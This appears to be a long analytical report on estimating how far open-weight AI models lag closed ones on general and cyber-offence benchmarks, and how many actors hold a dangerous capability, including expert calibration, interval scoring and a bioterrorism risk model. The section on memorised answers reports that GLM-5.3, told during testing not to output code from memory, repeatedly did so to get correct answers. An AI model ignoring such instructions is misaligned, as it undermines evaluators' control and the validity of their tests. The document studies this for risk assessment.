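Comparing models on one set of tests works only if somebody has run all of them on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating a common scale from many incomplete sets of results. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

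$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A computer finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 8 points above that scores 69% if the slope is 0.1 and 92% if it is 0.3, so the same difference in capability can produce a small gap in scores on one benchmark and a large gap on another. Adding 10 to every $C$ and every $D$ would leave the scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and GPT-5 is set at 150 by convention.

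Epoch AI reports that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. To convert this gap into a lag, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three from January 2023 to October 2025.

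The measured lag depends heavily on the word "significantly." Epoch repeatedly drew a random sample of the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher raises the lag to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that scored 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro was then five months old, so the lag that day was at least five months under the stricter rule. Noisier benchmark data also shorten the lag measured under the 5% rule, because they make it harder to show that a closed model is better.

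The 8-point gap suggests a delay longer than four months, because closed models took eight and a half months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

### An index for cyber capabilities

Epoch also has an index for cyber capabilities alone. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack on a known flaw, and only one of which is explicitly about defence (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the score the best closed models had on this index six to seven months earlier.

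The US government estimates a shorter lag for the same model. The Straits Times reports that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems. NIST's centre CAISI uses the same kind of scale as Epoch.

A jump in frontier capability could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose GLM-5.3 is better than Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, but worse than Mythos Preview, which selected defenders received on 7 April, and that no other closed model falls between them. GLM-5.3 was announced on 14 August, 6.2 months after the last closed model it matched and 4.2 months after the first one it failed to match. Both are valid measures of the lag, so an analyst has to know which one a published figure uses.

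The choice of release date matters less here. Counting from the day Z.ai put the parameters online, rather than from the announcement, adds about half a month. The announcement date is better for counting developers, because Z.ai had the model by then, while the upload date is better for counting people who run copies.

### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

*How far behind are open models?*, a study by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, reports the longest lags. It uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 measurements. For each benchmark, it sets a series of pass marks, usually 5 percentage points apart, and compares when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

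Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. According to the study, developers of open-weight models probably let benchmark questions into their training data, deliberately tune their models to the tests, or both.

Some of the difference may have other causes. Several testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems, which could raise the scores of closed models and exaggerate the gap. According to the study's own audit, independent testers ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks.

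### Why the estimates differ

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on the general index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on the cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| NIST, relayed by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 on cyber tests | about 4 |
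| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The estimates differ in the type of test, the rule for a match, and when they measure the lag. The lag grows by a day every day until a better follower comes out, then drops. If a new open-weight leader appears every three months and is four months behind on its release day, the lag climbs to seven months before the next release and averages 5.5. UK AISI measured on release days, when the lag is shortest, while Epoch's general index averages over all days. The 17-benchmark study also includes the wait between releases, because a new model usually passes several marks at once and closed models may have reached the lowest of them long before. One of the lags it measured for Kimi K2.5 was about ten months, although the model as a whole was less far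 behind.

Lag estimates do not always compare the same groups of models. NIST (2026), in its chart for GLM-5.2, compares the most capable US and Chinese models, whether open or closed. This choice has probably made little difference so far, since the 17-benchmark study got almost the same recent lags when it used only Chinese open-weight models. It would matter if Chinese developers began to keep their best models closed.

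The sources also disagree about the trend. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed since 2025. The 17-benchmark study found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, and Epoch's general average rose from three months to four. All of them could be right if open-weight developers have recently concentrated on cyber skills and fallen behind elsewhere. But UK AISI's newer range is based on two models and overlaps the older one, and Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 falls within that overlap. The evidence for a lasting reduction in the cyber lag is therefore weak.

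### Looking backward and looking forward

A lag runs from the leader's release date to the follower's, and analysts can assign it to either date. The *backward-looking* lag, assigned to the follower's date, is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model has just matched. The *forward-looking* lag, assigned to the leader's date, is the time open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. For example, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 are the backward-looking lag for January 2025 and the forward-looking lag for September 2024.

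Defenders need the forward-looking lag, which is how long they have to prepare for a capability that has just appeared. But nobody can measure it until a follower has caught up, so all the figures in the table are backward-looking. The two lags are equal only if the lag stays constant. If the backward-looking lag is six months today and grows by 0.1 months every month, followers will need $6/(1-0.1) \approx 6.7$ months to match today's frontier.

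A sudden jump in capability can widen the gap much further. On its cyber index, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models followed the old trend six months behind, they would need about 13 months to match Mythos Preview. But in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 came close to it after only four months. A forecast based on the old trend can therefore predict far too long a catch-up time, at least by some measures.

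### Counting the gaps that are still open

Estimates of future catch-up times have to account for *open gaps*, levels of capability that closed models have reached and open-weight models have not. Suppose an analyst has seen four gaps close, after 4, 5, 7 and 9 months, for a median of 6 months. Three more gaps are still open after 6, 8 and 10 months. Leaving them out biases the median downward, much as unreported acquisitions distort estimates of reporting delays.

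The *Kaplan–Meier method*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes open gaps for as long as the analyst has watched them. Each time a gap closes, the estimated share of gaps still open falls:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of gaps that close at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were still open and under observation just before.

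| Age in months | Under observation | Closing | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | $6/7 \approx 0.86$ |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | $0.86 \times 5/6 \approx 0.71$ |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | $0.71 \times 3/4 \approx 0.54$ |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | $0.54 \times 1/2 \approx 0.27$ |

The number of gaps under observation falls by two between the second and third rows because one gap closed at 5 months and another is only 6 months old, so nobody knows yet whether it will last to 7. The median is 9 months instead of 6 because the share of gaps still open first falls below one half at 9 months. According to the table, if a closed model reached a capability seven months ago, there is about a 46% chance that an open-weight model has matched it by now.

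The result is fragile because there are so few gaps. If the gap still open at 8 months had been open for only 6, three gaps would be under observation at month 7 instead of four. The estimated share still open would then fall to 0.48 that month, and the median would be 7 months. The estimated share never drops below 0.27, so we cannot use these data to work out how long the slowest quarter of the gaps will last.

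Kaplan–Meier also assumes that gaps still open will close at the same rate as older gaps did at the same age. This is doubtful after a jump like the one in April 2026. The gaps that Mythos Preview opened are among the youngest, and if they are harder to close than earlier ones, even the corrected median is too short.

### What the tests of GLM-5.3 measured

Several independent tests place GLM-5.3 at different positions relative to the frontier. Anthropic's test on ExploitBench could not separate it from Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a harder internal benchmark at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none. This is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has surpassed Opus 4.6, which came out about six months earlier. If the two models were equally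 able, all four successes would still go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time.

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 roughly matches Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on one benchmark but trails it on another. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which gives models credit for partial progress, the scores were 54.4% and 78.0%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is *saturated*, meaning that the best models already score about as high as its flawed questions allow. A saturated benchmark can show that a follower has reached the old frontier but not how far ahead the leaders have moved, so an analyst who used only CyberGym would miss the gap on ExploitBench and conclude that the lag was gone.

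Followers can also advance quickly between two measurements. In the joint test by UK AISI / CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3, released a month later, scored 32%. If Z.ai's 54.4% is comparable, the best open-weight score more than doubled in two months. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, in a test published on 30 October, also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. Comparing a model with an earlier one from the same developer measures progress, but estimating the lag requires a comparison with a closed model.

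Pogorelec reports that the three attack scenarios GLM-5.3 completed for Irregular followed a progression the firm first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 lags by about eight months if it is at the start of that progression, and by less if it is further along.

Not all closed models are at the frontier. On the same set of scenarios, Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for two of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. If the versions of the test are comparable, GLM-5.3 has overtaken both. The open-weight lag is measured from the first closed developer to reach a level, so it doesn't show when the second, third and fourth closed developers got there. Counting developers, $D$, requires a date for each of them.

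### Memorised answers

*Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs, the memorised code only supported a conclusion that the model had already reached, so it would be wrong to discard them all. The share of successes that depended on memory is therefore between 0% and 80%.

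Cutting off internet access does not help, since the model has memorised the code. Instructions did not help much either. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to get correct answers. Pogorelec adds that Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so contamination can inflate the scores of both open and closed models.

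The effect of memorization on the estimated lag depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In a hypothetical case, the best closed model scores 60% on a benchmark, the best open-weight model scores 50%, and the closed frontier has been gaining 2.5 percentage points a month. The estimated lag is $10/2.5 = 4$ months. If memorization accounts for 10 points of the open-weight score and none of the closed score, the true lag is $20/2.5 = 8$ months. The difference between the public and private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark study is about the same. If both scores are inflated by 10 points, the lag remains 4 months, assuming steady progress.

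### Weak elicitation, lucky scores and unreleased models

*Elicitation* means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better instructions, extra tools or more computing time. UK AISI's study made no special effort to do this, so its scores for open-weight models may be too low. In the invented case, 5 more points for the open-weight model would cut the lag from four months to two. Attackers who spend weeks adapting a model to one purpose may get more out of it than a tester who has to assess several models in a few days.

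Luck tends to make the lag look longer. The first model to reach a pass mark is often one that scored above its true ability, and closed models have more chances to do so because testers usually run more of them. Suppose several models have a true ability of 45%, the pass mark is 50%, and chance moves a score by about 4 points. Each model has an 11% probability of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 67% for ten closed models and 28% for three open-weight models. The closed group will probably seem to pass first even though the two groups are equally able. *How far behind are open models?* acknowledges this bias but does not correct for it.

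Unreleased models mostly have the opposite effect. An index can include only models with enough published results, and Epoch AI notes that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models. If the first company to reach a capability finished its model three months before anyone outside could test it, it had the capability three months earlier than the record shows. Followers also hold models back, but usually for less time if they intend to publish them.

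A named model may have several versions. Some early comparisons that put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview used an early internal version of Mythos, which was much weaker than the version defenders received in April. An analyst who mixed up the two versions could conclude that a second company had caught up within weeks, when it had only caught up with a version Anthropic had already improved on.

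### Why a score is only a lower bound

Passing an attack simulation shows that a model can complete it, but a model that fails might succeed with better tools or more attempts. Many evaluators therefore treat a test result as a *lower bound* on a model's ability. On this view, the number of models that have passed is a confirmed minimum for how many have the capability, and repeated failures can't prove that a model lacks it.

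The argument is sound for tasks that a model must complete from start to finish, like The Last Ones. It is weaker for questions that the model may have seen in training, because memorized answers can make the score overstate the model's ability. It also provides little evidence about real targets, since a simulation without active defenders is easier to attack than a guarded network.

A test result is a lower bound on a model's capability, but a measured lag is not a lower bound on the true lag, because it is the difference between two dates. If testers underestimate the follower, it caught up earlier than they measured and the true lag is shorter. If they underestimate the leader or never see its best model, the leader was ahead for longer and the true lag is longer. Both can happen in the same study. An analyst can reasonably say that GLM-5.2 had reached the level of early 2026 by June,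 but would need evidence about which model the testers underestimated more before calling the four-month lag a minimum or a maximum.

### How many people have the model

A lag shows when a downloadable model first reached a given capability level. It doesn't show how many people download that model, have the hardware and skill to run it, or want to use it to attack anyone. Tests can therefore help date a rise in $D$, the number of developers, but they cannot measure $C$, the number of holders running someone else's model.

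A developer's models can gain popularity while trailing others in capability. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and it scored 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-5. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by more than 1,000% since January, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Without a starting figure, we can't calculate total downloads from that percentage, and even a total would count files rather than the actors who hold them.

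The same assessment found 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That could be about 100,000 users with 1,000 queries each, or nearly 10 million with ten each. Most of these users were presumably not hacking, and the figure excludes people who ran the model on their own machines.

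## Combining the evidence and stating the uncertainty

Model records, test scores and misuse reports each cover only some of the holders, but a minister or a security team wants one number and an idea of how wrong it could be. The invented filter example ended with an estimate of 10.4 visible holders in month 3, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 14.5. Neither the estimate nor the interval includes holders that the indicators cannot detect.

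### Four sources of error

Suppose the analyst thinks the indicators see about 60% of holders, a larger share than in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale (a 95% interval from 37% to 98%). Dividing the visible count, 10.42 before rounding, by 0.6 gives 17.4 holders. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

$$0.028 + 0.25^2 \approx 0.090.$$

The 95% interval for the total is then 9.6 to 31.3. The new central estimate lies outside the old interval, so the assumed detection share matters more than the precision of the filter. A perfect filter would narrow the interval only to 10.6 to 28.4, while knowing the share exactly would narrow it to 12.5 to 24.1. An analyst with an extra month should therefore probably use it to improve the estimate of the share rather than to add another indicator of the same kind.

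Noise in the data, uncertain detection and uncertainty about the filter's parameters are three of the four sources of error. If the growth rate of 5% a month has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the variance rises by only 0.004, because the last good report was two months old. Doubling the variance $Q$ of the monthly shocks has a slightly larger effect and would widen the interval for visible holders to 6.8–16.0.

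The fourth source, a wrong model, does not fit naturally into the sum, because the sum depends on the equations being correct. An analyst can still assign some probability to an alternative model. For example, there might be a 10% chance that a stolen AI model was passed on unnoticed and that this multiplied the number of holders by about ten, with the same spread as the jumps in the filter example.

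| Errors included | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data (visible holders only) | 10.4 | 7.5 to 14.5 |
| Noise and uncertain detection | 17.4 | 9.6 to 31.3 |
| The same, plus an uncertain growth rate | 17.4 | 9.5 to 31.7 |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of an unseen jump | 18.1 | 9.6 to 350 |

Allowing for a possible jump hardly changes the central estimate but raises the upper end more than tenfold. The upper end depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely the jump is. It would be 37 with a 2% chance of a jump and about 580 with a 20% chance.

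Using a single detection share is also a simplification, because the 60% could be an average of 90% for developers and 40% for groups that run somebody else's model. With 6 visible developers and 4.4 visible others, the total is $6/0.9 + 4.4/0.4 \approx 17.7$. If the second group doubles, the total rises to 28.7 and the average share falls to 52%. An analyst who kept using 60% would report only 24.7. It is safer to estimate each group separately and add the results. Analysts usually do this by drawing thousands of random values for every uncertain quantity and looking at the spread of the totals.

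### Indicators that share a source

Several news outlets reported that GLM-5.3 had completed attack scenarios, but they were all describing the same tests by Irregular. Treating such reports as independent overstates the evidence. Suppose an analyst gives a company a 10% chance of having a capability, and a news report that it does is three times as likely if the company has it as if it doesn't. One report raises the probability to 25%. Two more independent reports would raise it to 75%, but if they only copied the first, it should stay at 25%.

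Partial overlap is more common than outright copying. A set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). For $n$ equally accurate sources whose errors all have correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much information as 3.6 independent sources, and adding more sources could never raise that number above five. With the correlation of 0.65 from the filter example, ten sources provide only as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

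The analyst can trace each indicator to its original observer and group the indicators by observer. An observation and any reports that only repeat it count as one piece of evidence. When two groups partly overlap, the analyst can estimate their correlation from past errors, if any are available.

The correlation between sources is often unknown. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a decision-maker who understands each source on its own but not how the sources are related, and who wants the best result under the worst possible correlation. If there are two possible states (such as many holders or few) and two actions (such as repairing now or waiting), an optimal strategy is to use one source and ignore the others. In more complicated decisions, combining sources can help, but only up to a number that depends on the decision. This standard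 is very cautious, and an analyst who knows which sources copied from others can do better.

### Expert judgement and how to check it

The detection share can come from overlapping lists or from known cases such as the Pegasus scan, but often analysts have to ask experts. A single number doesn't show how uncertain an expert is, so analysts usually ask for a low, a middle and a high value. If an expert gives a middle value of 60% and is 90% sure that the share lies between 40% and 90%, the standard deviation is about 0.25 on the log scale, as in the example.

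An analyst can test whether such intervals deserve trust by asking the expert *calibration questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the expert doesn't know. For example, the analyst could ask what share of Iraq's nuclear sites was on American planners' target list when the 1991 bombing began, or how many developers will have a model that completes The Last Ones by the end of March. About nine in ten of an expert's 90% intervals should contain the answer. If only five out of ten do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would get five or fewer about 0.2% of the time. Seven out of ten is less clear, because a well-calibrated expert would get seven or fewer 7% of the time.

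The analyst can then correct the intervals. If those labelled 90% contain the truth only half the time, they should be about 2.4 times as wide on the log scale. This lowers the bottom of the range for the detection share from 40% to 22%, which raises the corresponding estimate of the total from 26 holders to 47. The top of the range becomes 161%, which is impossible, so the analyst would need a distribution that stays between 0% and 100%.

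Good calibration scores are limited evidence that an estimate of the detection share is accurate, because the scores come from questions whose answers became known, and the detection share depends on how many holders remain undetected.

Experts' estimates also overlap, because experts read the same reports and talk to each other. *Combining Overlapping Information* addresses this problem. Suppose one expert averages reports 1 and 2, another averages reports 2 and 3, and the reports have independent errors, each with a variance of 1. Averaging the two experts' estimates counts report 2 twice and gives a variance of 0.375, but an analyst who assumed the experts were independent would claim 0.25. Averaging the three reports directly would give 0.33, so it is worth asking experts what they have read as well as what they conclude.

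Showing experts a draft analysis before asking for their estimates informs them but can also influence their answers. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) asked six specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with very good forecasting records) to review his estimates. They read a draft of his reasoning, gave their own 5th and 95th percentiles, saw a summary of everyone's answers and could then revise their own. Some individuals' ranges did not overlap, but the group medians were close to Righetti's. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had not read his draft first. He also used a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who answered without seeing his estimates.

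### Bounds or probabilities

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should first report what the data imply without untestable assumptions. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied this to the hidden number of infections early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. If we know nothing about the other 99.5%, the data are compatible with almost any infection rate.

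They then added assumptions that few people would dispute. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. They also assumed that positive results were correct and that between 10% and 40% of people with negative results were infected. Under these assumptions, the infection rate was between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and between 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy.

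Such wide bounds can still rule out some values. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but the bounds showed that at most 8.6% of all infected people had. Manski and Molinari consider it misguided to publish a single figure that depends on poorly justified assumptions. They also find it inadequate to try several strong assumptions in turn if none is realistic.

The same reasoning applies to developers of AI models. Suppose an analyst lists 40 candidates, investigates ten closely and finds that six hold the capability. Without further assumptions, the number of holders is between 6 and 36. If the analyst started with the most suspicious candidates, the other 30 are probably no more likely to be holders than the first ten. At the same 60% rate, at most 18 of them hold the capability, which lowers the upper bound to 24. For groups running private copies, which nobody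 can list, the upper bound may be little lower than the number of people with suitable hardware.

A Bayesian analyst would go further and assign probabilities to the untestable quantity. A defender who is told "6 to 24" has to act on some guess about where in that range the true number lies, and stating that guess as a probability lets others criticise it. The probabilities can also reflect useful things that experts often know but cannot prove, for instance that an unfamiliar company lacks the staff to train a large model.

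The case against it is that the data never correct a bad guess. Suppose the visible count is exactly 10.4 and the detection share is somewhere between 20% and 100%, so there are between 10.4 and 52 holders. An analyst could express ignorance in at least three ways:

| What the analyst treats as equally likely | Median total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every detection share from 20% to 100% | 17 | 10.6 to 47 |
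| Every share on a log scale | 23 | 10.8 to 50 |
| Every total from 10.4 to 52 | 31 | 11.4 to 51 |

All three look neutral, but the medians differ by a factor of 1.8, and more data on visible holders would not bring them together. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) reports that when the data can only bound a quantity, prior information still affects the estimate of that quantity however large the sample is, although its effect on the estimated bounds disappears as the sample grows. The intervals in the table also lie strictly inside the bounds, even though the data do not exclude the values at the edges. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, describes it as a known result that Bayesian intervals for such quantities are too narrow by the usual standard of coverage over repeated samples.

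Robust Bayesian analysis is a compromise in which the analyst uses a set of plausible priors and reports the range of results. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that researchers often use it for decisions where the data give only bounds. In the example, the median would be "17 to 31, depending on the prior". Publishing the bounds next to the Bayesian estimate takes one extra line and lets readers see how much of the precision comes from judgement.

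### What a published estimate should contain

The report for month 3 of the invented example could look like this, if investigators had confirmed eight holders by then:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Confirmed minimum | 8 holders |
| Central estimate | 18 |
| 50% interval | 14 to 23 |
| 90% interval | 11 to 170 |
| Bounds if the indicators see at least a fifth of holders | 8 to 72 |
| If the detection share is 30% instead of 60% | The estimate doubles to about 36 |
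| If an unseen jump is impossible | The 90% interval becomes 11 to 29 |
| If the monthly growth rate is zero instead of 5% | The estimate falls to about 16 |
| Open-weight model with the capability | None known on the date of the estimate |

The possible jump barely affects the 50% interval, but it raises the upper end of the 90% interval from 29 to 170. Readers who saw only the 50% interval would miss the small chance of a much larger number, while those who saw only the 90% interval might think that 100 holders were about as likely as 18. The bounds go no higher than 72 because they do not allow for a jump after which the indicators would cover less than a fifth of all holders.

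The report should list its assumptions in order of how much they change the estimate. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive for US intelligence agencies better known as ICD 203, has a similar rule. Analysts should state the assumptions an argument depends on, explain what follows if they are wrong, and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change the judgement.

The last row needs its own statement because it can make the rest of the table obsolete. Once an open-weight model has the capability, an estimate of 18 can cover at most the developers and the groups that somebody could in principle detect. Testing the best downloadable models shows fairly reliably whether any has the capability. The statement needs a date and a pass mark, such as "completes The Last Ones in at least one of ten attempts".

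Each edition should explain what changed since the previous one, as ODNI also requires. Suppose the previous report assumed a detection share of 80% and this one assumes 60%. With the same visible count of 10.4, the estimate rises from 13.0 to 17.4, and readers would naturally conclude that a third more actors had the capability. If each edition is archived with its data, code and assumed shares, anyone can recalculate the old estimate with the new share and see that the changed assumption accounts for the whole increase.

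### Scoring the intervals

Analysts can score their intervals only on the observable parts of the count, such as the number of developers that pass a test by a given date. The simplest measure is *coverage*, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. Epidemiologists can measure it without waiting years. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasts based on wastewater, calculates coverage on a single date as the proportion of locations whose interval contains the outcome. An analyst of AI could similarly predict results for many developers and tests at once, though one surprising release would affect many of those results together.

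Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. An analyst could predict "0 to a billion" nine times and something absurd the tenth time, and the 90% intervals would have perfect coverage. The *interval score* prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the formula for an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$:

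$$IS = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so every unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 points to the score. If one analyst predicts 6 to 12 developers and another predicts 8 to 10, an outcome of 9 gives them scores of 6 and 2. An outcome of 11 gives them 6 and 22.

With this penalty, analysts get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Raising the upper end by one unit adds one penalty point but removes 20 if the outcome lies above it. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds 5%, so the best upper end is the value that the analyst thinks the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding. Statisticians call a score that rewards honest reporting in this way *proper*.

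The *weighted interval score* averages the scores of several intervals and the error of the median. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked teams for a median and 11 intervals, but a median with 50% and 90% intervals would be enough to start. Counts that range from ten to several thousand should be converted to logarithms before scoring, or the largest will dominate the average.

The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The second gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer. The first does slightly better on the *logarithmic score*, which depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome, because its wider spread gave 190 a higher probability. Closeness seems the better criterion for a defender planning how much to prepare. Bracher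 and colleagues think the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly wrong forecast is very damaging, and a missed open-weight release could be one of those.

### Words for probabilities

Ministers often read a sentence rather than a table, so the words need fixed meanings. Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued for the consistent use of a few expressions for odds when he was a CIA analyst. ICD 203 now prescribes seven steps:

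| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45% to 55% |
| Likely, probable | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

In the invented report, the probability of more than 15 holders is 71%, which is "likely". The probability of more than 30 is 13%, and the probability of more than 100 is 7%. Both count as "very unlikely", so the verbal labels hide a difference that may matter to a defender.

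The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could write that more than 15 actors likely hold the capability, then add in a second sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because the detection share comes from experts. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it, which was one reason Congress ordered regular reviews of analytic standards.

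Readers do not always interpret probability words as analysts intend. In a survey published by the CIA, people largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible" or "might". Policy offices consistently took the expressions to mean lower probabilities than intelligence analysts did. Printing the percentage next to the word avoids this problem, though analysts may not often do it. A longtime writer and editor of assessments complained in The Cipher Brief that the scale is cumbersome and that only a tiny share of those assessments had used it.

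### From a count to a risk estimate

Righetti's model builds a risk estimate on a count. It estimates the expected yearly deaths from epidemics that an individual or a very small group might cause with an engineered virus by multiplying six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could succeed in the laboratory, the share who could also manage the practical side, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The product of the first three is the closest equivalent to the number of holders.

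He estimates the first four separately for three groups. The last two rows here follow from his central values:

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
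| Share of all capable people | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Share of the risk | 74% | 19% | 6% |

He labels the third row in his tables as the share who would be caught or stopped, but elsewhere defines it as a success rate. His simulations give 89,000 capable people, with a 90% interval from 23,000 to 405,000, and a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year.

If every group is twice as large as estimated, the risk doubles. Doubling only the number of biology PhDs would raise the risk by 74%, while doubling only the "other" group would raise it by just 6%, even though this would add more than twice as many capable people as doubling the PhDs. An accurate count of holders can therefore mislead about the risk if it treats them all alike.

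Righetti then supposes that future AI systems raise laboratory success among the graduates from 1% to 11%, with smaller effects on the other groups, and also help with planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less inclined to attack. The sevenfold figure assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try once AI makes success easier. Without that assumption, his central values imply about a fourfold rise.

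An error in the count could affect a decision here. He estimates the extra harm from this scenario at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, and compares this with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The graduates now account for about 60% of the risk. If there are 10 million of them, the lower end of his range, instead of 20 million, the extra harm falls to about $66 billion. The specialists who reviewed his work put the number of capable people in the scenario at 350,000, about a third of his figure, and the yearly risk at 0.6%.

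Righetti mostly estimated the share of capable people who try an attack from surveys, case studies and forecasts, so an error in the number of capable people carries through to the risk estimate. The error would partly cancel if Righetti had instead divided the number of past attacks by that same count, because too low a count would make the share too high.

Even so, other parts of the calculation are weaker than the count. He rates the evidence on the number of capable people as strong, and the evidence on laboratory success and on who would try as weak. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, the reviewers' answers span about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the risk of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

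A risk calculation also needs the average count rather than the median, because expected harm grows in proportion to the number of holders. In the invented report, the median is 18, but the 10% chance of a jump raises the average to 46. If each holder had a 1% chance of causing a serious attack each year, using the median would give an estimate of about one attack every six years, while using the average would give about one every two years.
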